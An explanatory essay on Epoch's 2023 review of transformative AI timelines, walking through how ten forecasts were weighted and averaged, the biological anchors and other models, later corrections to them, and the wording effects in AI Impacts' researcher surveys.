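# Epoch's 2023 review of transformative AI timelines

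## What the review did and how it combined ten forecasts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a specified level of AI will arrive, given as probabilities over future years. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) compares ten such forecasts. It came out on 17 January 2023, when all three worked at Epoch, a research group that studies the development of advanced AI and is now called Epoch AI. Five of the forecasts came from explicit models, and the other five were judgments by people or groups. Epoch staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it and averaged the two groups separately, which gave a median arrival date of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments.

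Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The comparison goes back to the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined by ability rather than effect, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Either TAI or AGI could in principle come some years before the other.

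Forecasters usually express a timeline as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. A median of 2045 means the event is equally likely to happen before or after 2045, but there could still be a large chance of it happening in 2030 or in 2100.

Forecasters can arrive at such a curve in two broad ways. They can take the inside view and reason from the detailed causes of progress, such as the growth of computing power, or they can take the outside view, setting those details aside and looking at base rates, meaning how often events of this broad kind have happened before.

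Epoch AI wanted the review to gather the influential estimates in one place with a short account of each method, summarise each forecast in the same few numbers, and report how much Epoch's own staff trusted each one. Epoch called the review descriptive, and its website let readers enter their own weights and see the resulting average. In issue #7 of their newsletter *Future Matters*, Van der Merwe and Stafforini called the review the best existing summary of what was known about AI timelines.

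The review included only forecasts that came with a reasonably detailed explanation and could be summarized in probabilities. These criteria excluded David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, an influential projection of economic growth without an explicit AI forecast, and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which Epoch AI thought was less fully explained. They also excluded financial markets. When a reader asked about markets under the forum version of the review, *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023), Sevilla answered that deriving a full probability distribution from interest rates would take several assumptions, for instance about economic growth after TAI, and that nobody had done it as far as Epoch knew.

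### The ten inputs

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computation as nature needed to produce human intelligence. Davidson's (2021) "semi-informative priors" model, from *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, is based on how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI without success. A third model extrapolates the rate of past insights in AI, and a fourth estimates when computers will be able to emulate a whole human brain. A fifth is based on how often the world economy has moved to a much faster mode of growth. The biological anchors and brain emulation models use the inside view, and the other three use the outside view.

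The judgments come from five sources. One is AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Two others are the forecasting platform Metaculus and Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests. The last two are a personal update that Cotra published in 2022 and Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021).

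Nearly all of these forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. AI Impacts collected its answers between June and August of that year, and the Metaculus figure is from 11 October. The exception is Samotsvety's forecast, which carried the most weight among the judgment-based forecasts. Samotsvety met on 21 January 2023, at Epoch's request, to update an older forecast. The review was already out by then, and Epoch replaced the old numbers with the new ones, which put transformative AI markedly earlier.

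The inputs also forecast different things. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Samotsvety used an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to unmask the machine. The machine had to match a person in the top 5% for knowledge who could consult experts, and the forecasters were told to take this definition in spirit. Metaculus required general robotic abilities as well as a Turing test. The brain emulation model gives a date only for the emulation, not for TAI. Doing every task better and more cheaply than humans is harder than matching them at virtually any cognitive task, so some of the spread in the table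 below may come from different definitions rather than different opinions. Epoch AI warned that the averages need "an extra pinch of salt" for this reason.

| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
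| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Phase transitions in growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| *Published average of models* | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| **Judgments** | | | | | |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
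| Cotra, personal forecast | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| *Published average of judgments* | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

### Weights and curves

Eight staff members supplied the weights. For each model, they estimated the probability that its assumptions and method were essentially accurate. For each judgment-based forecast, they estimated the probability that the forecaster was well calibrated on this problem (a forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time). Epoch AI then scaled each person's weights to add up to one and averaged them across the eight people. The resulting weights reflect the staff's relative trust in the ten forecasts, not their own timelines, so someone who put 0.76 on biological anchors might still have expected TAI well before or after 2052.

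Because the five model weights were scaled to add up to one, respondents could not express the view that all five models were probably wrong. A respondent who thought biological anchors had a 20% chance of being roughly right, and the other four models 5% each, would have ended up giving biological anchors a weight of 0.50.

(There is a small discrepancy in the published weights. The eight individual lists average 0.52 for biological anchors and 0.14 for phase transitions, against the 0.50 and 0.16 in the table. It changes the result for 2050 by less than a percentage point.)

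Most of the forecasts gave only a few points, such as 50% by 2060, rather than a complete curve. Epoch AI filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution to each forecast's known points, a method it took from AI Impacts, which had done the same with each respondent's answers. The gamma distribution is a standard family of curves for waiting times, defined by two numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Its cumulative probability starts at zero and climbs towards 100%.

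A gamma curve can pass exactly through two known points but generally not through three, as Adamczewski (2024) explained in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later study of the AI Impacts data. Some individual fits in that study were very poor, yet the average over the whole survey hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones. A large survey can include many bad fits without much effect on its average, but each curve has more influence in a group of five.

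In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI could not fit a curve to "more than 10%", so it ignored that figure and used the other two. A gamma curve that takes forty years to rise from 50% to 67% must be very stretched out at the late end, so it has to rise steeply at the start to reach 50% by 2060. The fitted curve therefore gives 10% by 2024 and 24% by 2030. Neither figure contradicts what Karnofsky wrote, but it would be a mistake to quote them as Karnofsky's views. Epoch AI cautioned that it expected the extrapolation to miss important aspects of those views.

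The Samotsvety forecast changed in a similar way. The team's own average was a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median of 2041. David Atkinson, who co-wrote the review, refitted the eight individual forecasts with gamma curves and reported the result in a comment on the forum post *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023). The median moved only to 2043, but the figure for 2100 rose from 81% to 89%. Part of the reason is probably that a gamma curve always rises toward 100%, while two of the eight forecasters put the chance of AGI *ever* arriving at 80% to 90%, because some other catastrophe might come first.

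### Two kinds of average

For the models, the review used a linear average: multiply each model's probability by its weight and add up. The justification is an identity of probability theory. If exactly one of several sets of assumptions is true, then the probability of TAI by some year is the probability of the first set times the probability of TAI given that set, plus the same product for the second, and so on. The staff weights stand in for the probabilities of the assumptions. For 2050, in percentages, the table gives:

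0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 + 0.16 × 8 = 28.9

The published figure is 27%, because Epoch AI averaged the fitted curves, and these do not pass exactly through every number in the table.

For the judgments it used the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 60% becomes 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. One raises each forecaster's odds to the power of the weight, multiplies the results together, and turns the product back into a probability. The five judgments for 2050 correspond to odds of 0.67, 1.70, 1.50, 1.50 and 0.79, in the order of the table:

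0.67^0.08 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.40 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 ≈ 1.34

Odds of 1.34 are a probability of 1.34/2.34, or 57%, as published.

The rule for treating the groups differently comes from *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), an earlier post by Sevilla, who co-wrote the review. When each forecaster has already weighed everything they know, Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds. It had done better than the plain average and the median in the two large empirical comparisons Sevilla knew of. It is also the only method that makes the group behave like a single Bayesian reasoner, in that pooling the forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same answer as updating first and pooling afterwards. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the plain average is. In Adamczewski's example, one of two forecasts changes from 1% to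 0.1% while the other stays at 10%. The plain average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Whether this sensitivity is useful depends on whether the extreme forecaster knows something or is merely overconfident.

The plain average is for models whose assumptions are mutually exclusive. In a 2021 post, Sevilla gives the example of one forecast that assumes TAI will come from present-day machine learning methods and another that assumes it will come from emulated brains.

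Daniel Eth, a reader of the review, objected to roughly this case. Brain emulation and machine learning are different routes to TAI. If both are open at once, a weighted average is the wrong operation, because a second route can only bring the date forward. The table's figures for 2050 are 47% for biological anchors and 25% for brain emulation. If these were two independent routes, the chance that at least one had succeeded would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. Their average with equal weights is 36%, lower than the first route has by itself. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already allow for brain emulation implicitly. That is a fair answer for those models, but it doesn't justify averaging the two routes in the example. The problem makes little difference to the review's result, since brain emulation had a weight of 0.03.

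Another reader, commenting on the 2021 post, doubted the distinction, arguing that a person's judgment is also a kind of model. Sevilla tentatively answered that what matters is how much the forecasters draw on different information. The line between the two groups is blurry by that test.

The choice of method hardly changes the combined result for the five judgment-based forecasts. The geometric mean of odds and the linear average both give 57% by 2050. By 2100 they differ slightly, at 88% and 85% respectively, mostly because Cotra's 97%, which is odds of 32 to 1, raises the geometric mean of odds more than the linear average.

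### How much depends on the weights

The table suggests that the weights matter more than the aggregation method, at least for the 2050 figure, although Epoch AI concluded that the average of the models is sensitive to the weights "and even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". Combining the five models by the geometric mean of odds lowers the 2050 figure from 29% to 24%. Changing the weights moves it much more. Respondent 3 put 0.83 on biological anchors and nothing on brain emulation or the insights-based model, which gives 41%. Respondent 5, a colleague in the same small research group, put 0.14 on biological anchors and 0.79 on the three outside-view models together, which gives 16%. For the five judgment-based forecasts, all eight sets of weights give between 54% and 59%, because those forecasts were close together to begin with.

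The remark about methodology makes more sense for the far end of the curve. The published average of the models does not reach 90% until 3022. In a linear average, a slow model holds the total down in proportion to its weight for as long as its own probability stays low. If the forecasts were combined as odds instead, a single model close to certainty could outweigh the rest, and the 90% date would probably fall centuries earlier.

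For a related reason, small errors in the probabilities can move the median of 2089 a long way. By 2100 biological anchors has reached 78% and, on the table's figures, contributes 39 of the combined forecast's 51 percentage points. The three outside-view models hold almost half the weight but have reached only 15% to 21%. The combined curve is therefore nearly flat when it crosses 50%, rising from 50% in 2089 to 54% in 2100. An error of four points, which is small for a calculation like this one, moves the median by about a decade. Using the table's own numbers instead of the fitted curves would push it into the late 2090s. With respondent 3's weights the median would fall around 2060. With respondent 5's weights the combined probability reaches only 33% by 2100, so there is no median this century.

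The curve for the judgment-based forecasts is much steeper where it crosses 50%. It rises seven percentage points between 2045 and 2050, so the same four-point error would shift its median by about three years.

### The gap between 2089 and 2045

The review does not combine all ten forecasts into a single figure. The staff weighted the models by how much they trusted each one, and did the same separately for the judgments, but Epoch AI never asked them how much they trusted one group relative to the other. On 5 February 2023, a reader named Vasco Grilo commented on Sevilla's forum post that the two medians were 44 years apart, with a midpoint of 2067. He wondered whether the team had thought about how to weight the two types, but the thread contains no reply.

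Most of the gap comes from the three outside-view models. If they are dropped and the staff's weights for the other two are kept, the models' median falls to about 2053, eight years after the judgments' median. Epoch AI gave much the same explanation. It said that most of the people and groups behind the judgments probably reasoned from recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs, with little regard for base rates. It also said that some of its staff weighted the inside and outside views equally and the others favoured the inside view. That description fits seven of the eight lists fairly well, but not respondent 5's.

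Weighting the models and judgments equally would give a median of roughly 2060, not Grilo's 2067, because one has to average the curves before finding the median, and the judgments' curve rises much faster. But the two probably should not be averaged. Epoch AI called the models "prior-forming" and the judgments "posterior-forming", meaning that the models are material for a first opinion and the judgments are opinions people reach after considering such material. Taken literally, this means that the judgments' 2045 already takes the models into account, so averaging it with the models' 2089 would count the models twice. It also means that the forecasters had considered the outside-view models and largely set them aside. The review took no position on whether they were right to do so.

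## The five explicit models and how their assumptions have held up

The staff gave half of their weight to biological anchors, the main alternative to the outside view among the five models. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked in what year a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single AI model that would amount to TAI once many copies were running.

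Forecasters had long used the brain as a benchmark. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010 and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Moravec looked at how much computation a brain performs, while Cotra asked about the far larger amount needed to *train* something as capable as a brain.

### How biological anchors works

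Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then projected how much a developer could afford in each later year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the required amount. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

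Nobody knew the required amount, so Cotra took six estimates from biology. The simplest is the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. At Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second, a billion seconds come to 10^24. Cotra's median for this anchor is much higher, at 10^28. In a 2022 guide to the report, Epoch AI explained that human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterpart, and that a low figure would have made TAI likely at the scale of AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft. (Google's language model PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, so the unadjusted figure was already too low.)

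At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, and arrived at 10^41 FLOP.

Most of the weight went to three "neural network" anchors, which start from the power of the brain rather than its history. Cotra calculated the training computation as

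F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16, ten times the brain's rate, to allow for designs cruder than the brain's. P is the number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training. Cotra's central figure was 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is a scaling law, fitted to experiments, that gives the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters.

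H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It may be about a second for writing grammatical English, but it could be years if a transformative model needs abilities that evolution shaped over whole generations. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long ranges, each spanning a factor of a thousand. With H at 30 seconds, in the middle of the short range, training on 3 × 10^14 data points would take 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32 FLOP.

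The genome anchor uses the same F but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, together with a long horizon.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
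| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All six far too low | none | 10% |

The middle of this distribution lies somewhere around 10^35, twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-3.

To estimate how much computation would be affordable, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

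Together these rates make effective compute (the computation used multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that pace, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 30 years. This rough version of the model leaves out the ceilings and the early jump in spending, but it comes close to the actual median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably find other routes to transformative AI.

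### Why the date came out too late

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept Cotra's distribution for the required computation and rebuilt the rest of the model. In Davidson's version, once AI can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, both improve faster, and the resulting systems can do more of the work. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to perform 20% of them. In the simulation, the median time between the two is about three years.

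Davidson also allowed for larger training budgets, and for reaching full automation early by giving weaker systems enormous amounts of computation to run on. The median year for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043, where AGI means AI that could readily do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The simulation leaves out data shortages and delays between developing an AI and using it, both of which would make the date later.

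Scott Alexander (2026) reviewed the model's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and thinks even 2043 now looks late. He relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Davidson's assumptions against data Epoch AI had since gathered. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in computation and 3.0-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra and Davidson were close to correct about spending and prices, but they assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was 200%.

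Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, which seems high. Crox put the figure in Davidson's original model at about 2.5x, and Cotra's rates after 2025 imply the same. With either figure, algorithms account for more than half of the shortfall. In the rough calculation above, raising algorithmic progress alone to 3.0x a year moves the date from about 2050 to 2036, and using the full 10.7x growth in effective compute moves it to 2032.

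Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from Hernandez and Brown (2020), which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities a transformative model would need. Alexander argues that the opposite happened, because matching an old classifier was an easy task with little left to gain, while the frontier had far more room for improvement. Cotra had warned readers about this part of the report: "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

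Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was sound and that one bad estimate, plus a few smaller errors in the same direction, made its result wrong. As evidence, he cites Crox's finding that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But Crox made two changes, and the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040, the date in the original model's central run, to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, this implies that full automation is much closer than the anchors suggest, so Crox cut the required computation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That change alone moved the date to 2032. The 2030 figure is the average of three scenarios, ranging from 2026 to 2035, that include both changes.

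So a large part of the correction came from replacing the biological estimate of the required computation, an estimate that Alexander counts among the model's successes. Crox's replacement is also uncertain, since the 2.5% was a judgment that Crox found hard to support with data.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain too. Epoch AI has since warned that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data, or from a few innovations that help more at larger scale, rather than from steady improvement in algorithms. We can be fairly confident that Cotra's figure was too low, but less confident that the 3.0 figure will hold into the 2030s.

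### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He saw no reason to estimate the computation AI would need from the amount used by brains or evolution, and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, he argued, people working hard on the problem would probably find better ones sooner. Yudkowsky gave few dates, though Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* mentions a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

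Alexander finds that no such new approach had appeared by 2026. The nearest candidate was the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they use more computation while answering, which Alexander judges too small to count. But Yudkowsky's argument required only that existing methods work early or that somebody replace them, and existing methods did work early. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the date was too late, for a reason that had little to do with the failure of Cotra's approach. The argument also provides no way to estimate how much too late the date was, and someone could have made it against any long forecast in 1980.

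The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, would continue. If prices fall for enough decades, even the computation required by the evolution anchor becomes affordable. Alexander thinks this mattered little, because AGI looks likely to arrive before the trend breaks. A more accurate criticism was Nostalgebraist's passing remark that Cotra had based the algorithms forecast on a single paper about image classifiers. The post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* also noted that Cotra had spent little time on prices, algorithms and spending compared with the anchors.

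Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that Cotra used wide distributions for the required computation but single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. The model therefore left out much of the uncertainty about those rates, and its 8% chance of TAI by 2030 was too low even given what Cotra knew. I think this is the most useful of the criticisms, because Cotra could have acted on it without knowing which way the estimate was wrong.

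Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the model's weaknesses but still defended it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On that reading, the model is useful for its conclusion that TAI is likely this century even if developers do little more than scale up the methods of 2020, not for its 2052 date. Nothing since has counted against that conclusion.

A model of this kind can also show where people disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted several of the inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 when run with the superforecasters' numbers. Asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. Their views on prices and spending can't explain a gap that large, so they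 must have doubted the model's estimate of the required computation or the framework itself.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's other model, with a weight of 0.28, is designed to use almost none of this evidence. In the 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Once a year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson then asks what probability they should give to AGI being built by a certain date.

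One answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(n + 2) if all n trials so far have failed. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance in the sixteen years to 2036. But the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten, which would have been unreasonable to believe about AGI in 1956.

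Davidson therefore chose a lower starting point, the first-trial probability, written 1/N. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v (the number of "virtual successes") controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Take N = 300, v = 1 and 64 failures. The chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of failing in all of the following sixteen years is

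363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

since everything in between cancels. That leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036, in agreement with the 4% in Davidson's report.

The result depends almost entirely on N. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other kinds of project, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. Eleven such technologies took a median of 75 years. But Davidson thought all the comparisons were weak and considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of between 1.5% and 9%.

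The estimate also depends on how a trial is defined. The central estimate is 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, and 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for the largest systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contain many trials. Davidson gave the three versions equal starting weights, assigned a further 10% to AGI being impossible, and lowered each version's weight according to how strongly it had predicted success by 2020. This gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

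A model like this barely reacts to recent progress. In the version with yearly trials, six more years without AGI lower the chance for the following year from 1/364 to 1/370. The result is the same whether AI stood still in those years or went from writing clumsy paragraphs to proving famous theorems, because the formula counts six failures either way. The version based on computation responds to faster growth in computation, but not to what the resulting systems can do.

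Davidson listed this among the framework's weaknesses, and in 2021 expected it to make the near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were still far from AGI. The same omission now makes them too low. Davidson also described the output as a prior, a starting probability for people to update with other evidence. The review averaged it with the other models before anyone had updated it, so the late dates it contributes to the median of 2089 result partly from leaving that evidence out.

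### Growth modes, insights and emulated brains

The phase-transition model (0.16) has a similar limitation. It builds on the economist Robin Hanson's counts of how many times the world economy doubled in size between one mode of growth and the next, as with the arrival of farming and then of industry. The model turns those counts into a probability distribution for the number of doublings before the next transition. Because there are so few past cases, the result depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Epoch AI noted that a Pareto distribution, which allows for some extremely long waits, gives much later dates than an exponential one. The user must also supply the probability that the next transition will come from AI, and there is no historical base rate for that.

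At 3% annual growth, the economy doubles in about 23 years, so about a sixth of one doubling time has passed since the review. AI progress can't affect the forecast until it shows up in economic growth, and by then the forecast would be of little use.

The insights-based model (0.03) starts with a guess at what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. It then extends the rate of past discoveries in a straight line, counting those since 1945 that were at least as important as the LSTM, a 1990s neural network design for processing sequences. Epoch AI pointed out that discoveries could come more slowly than this if the easy ones are gone, or faster if growing investment speeds up the search. A more basic problem is that counting discoveries misses the gains from applying existing ideas with vastly more computation, which account for much of the progress since 2020.

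Whole brain emulation (0.03) means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The model has separate probability distributions for when the hardware, funding, scanning technology and neuroscience will be ready, and emulation arrives once all four are. It treats the four as independent, which probably makes the date too late. If each were equally likely to be ready by 2064, each would need a chance of about 84% for the combined chance to be 50%. If progress in one helped the others, as better scanning would surely help neuroscience, the combined chance would be higher. The distributions are largely the author's own guesses. Epoch AI explained the low weight by saying that current AI progress has little to do with emulation, and that the model relied on projections of computing power that had not come true.

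Emulation is also a separate route to TAI, which is why Eth objected to averaging its forecast with those of the other models. Epoch AI suggested reading the forecast as a latest date for TAI in case machine learning fails or proves very slow. Even that reading assumes that work on emulation would continue regardless of progress in machine learning. If machine learning produces TAI first, finishing an emulated brain will be much less profitable.

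## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Only one of the review's five judgment-based forecasts came from AI researchers as a group, and Epoch's staff gave it the lowest weight of the five, 0.08. In 2022 AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible by 2059, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

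The weights measured how likely each source was to be well calibrated, and publishing at a machine learning conference is no evidence of that. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, that respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill. But none of the review's other inputs drew on hundreds of people working in the field, and AI Impacts took care with the sample. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that the team wrote to every author it could find, kept the invitation vague about the topic and paid people to answer.

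The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, so the results may be biased. In 2023, researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to reply than others, and those who did reply expected HLMI about 11 years earlier. This is the one clear bias affecting the forecast dates, and it probably made them slightly too late. Grace still advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

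### Tasks and occupations

A larger problem is that AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways and gets very different answers. Most respondents receive the HLMI question, which is about every *task*. The rest say when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labor. These are the years in which each combined forecast reached 50%:

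| Survey | Replies | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

(The 2022 figure for HLMI was 2059 when Epoch used it. AI Impacts later cleaned the data and changed its code slightly, which moved it to 2060.)

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But because the assignment was random, the two groups probably held similar views, so the gap must come from the questions.

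Nobody knows which part of the questions is responsible. In an earlier preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested several possibilities. Respondents to the occupations question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. They may also have pictured more physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

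Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make that last mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organization RAND. They describe the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists can misread the question this way, many respondents answering quickly probably did too.

Some evidence supports the earlier date. AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending each answer at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years to human-level performance, much closer to the 24 years of the 2023 HLMI forecast than to the 93 years for occupations. But each answer covers only one area, and a machine that could do everything would not arrive until the slowest area reached human level.

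Epoch used the earlier of the two answers because AI Impacts had not yet analysed the occupations question when it published the 2022 results. AI Impacts warned at the time that 2059 was probably too early as an overall estimate from the survey. The survey had such a low weight that this made little difference to the review. If its probability for 2050 had been 20% instead of 40%, the combined figure for the five judgments would have fallen from 57% to about 55%.

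The form of the question affects the answers, as does the wording. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents a probability and asks for a year, and gives the other half a number of years and asks for a probability. In the 2023 data, the median respondent in the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the median respondent in the second group gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The median probability for full automation of occupations within 20 years was 2%.

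These are raw answers, so the statistical processing can't explain the differences. The questions alone make any single date from a survey like this uncertain by decades, and that uncertainty would remain even if AI Impacts surveyed every researcher in the world. Comparing surveys that use the same wording is safer, though even the direction of change can depend on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

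### From the answers to a headline year

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the processing affected the result. The choice of average mattered more than the choice of curve, mainly because it changed the spread. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Taking the median instead makes the combined curve start lower and finish higher, which implies more confidence, but the year in which it crosses 50% stays about the same.

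On the occupations question, many respondents' curves are close to 0% for years around 2080 to 2100, and many others are close to 100%. The mean lies in the middle, where there are few respondents. A minority who think full automation is extremely remote can also hold the mean down for centuries, and it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski's headline estimate is a 50% chance by 2073, 26 years later than the published HLMI date. Nearly all of that difference comes from treating the tasks and occupations questions as two versions of the same question and giving them equal weight. Whether this is right depends on why the answers differ. If respondents misread the occupations question as a question about adoption, merging the two mixes forecasts of capability with forecasts of adoption, but if they thought harder about that question, leaving it out discards the better answers.

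Articles that report a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, which is for tasks rather than occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

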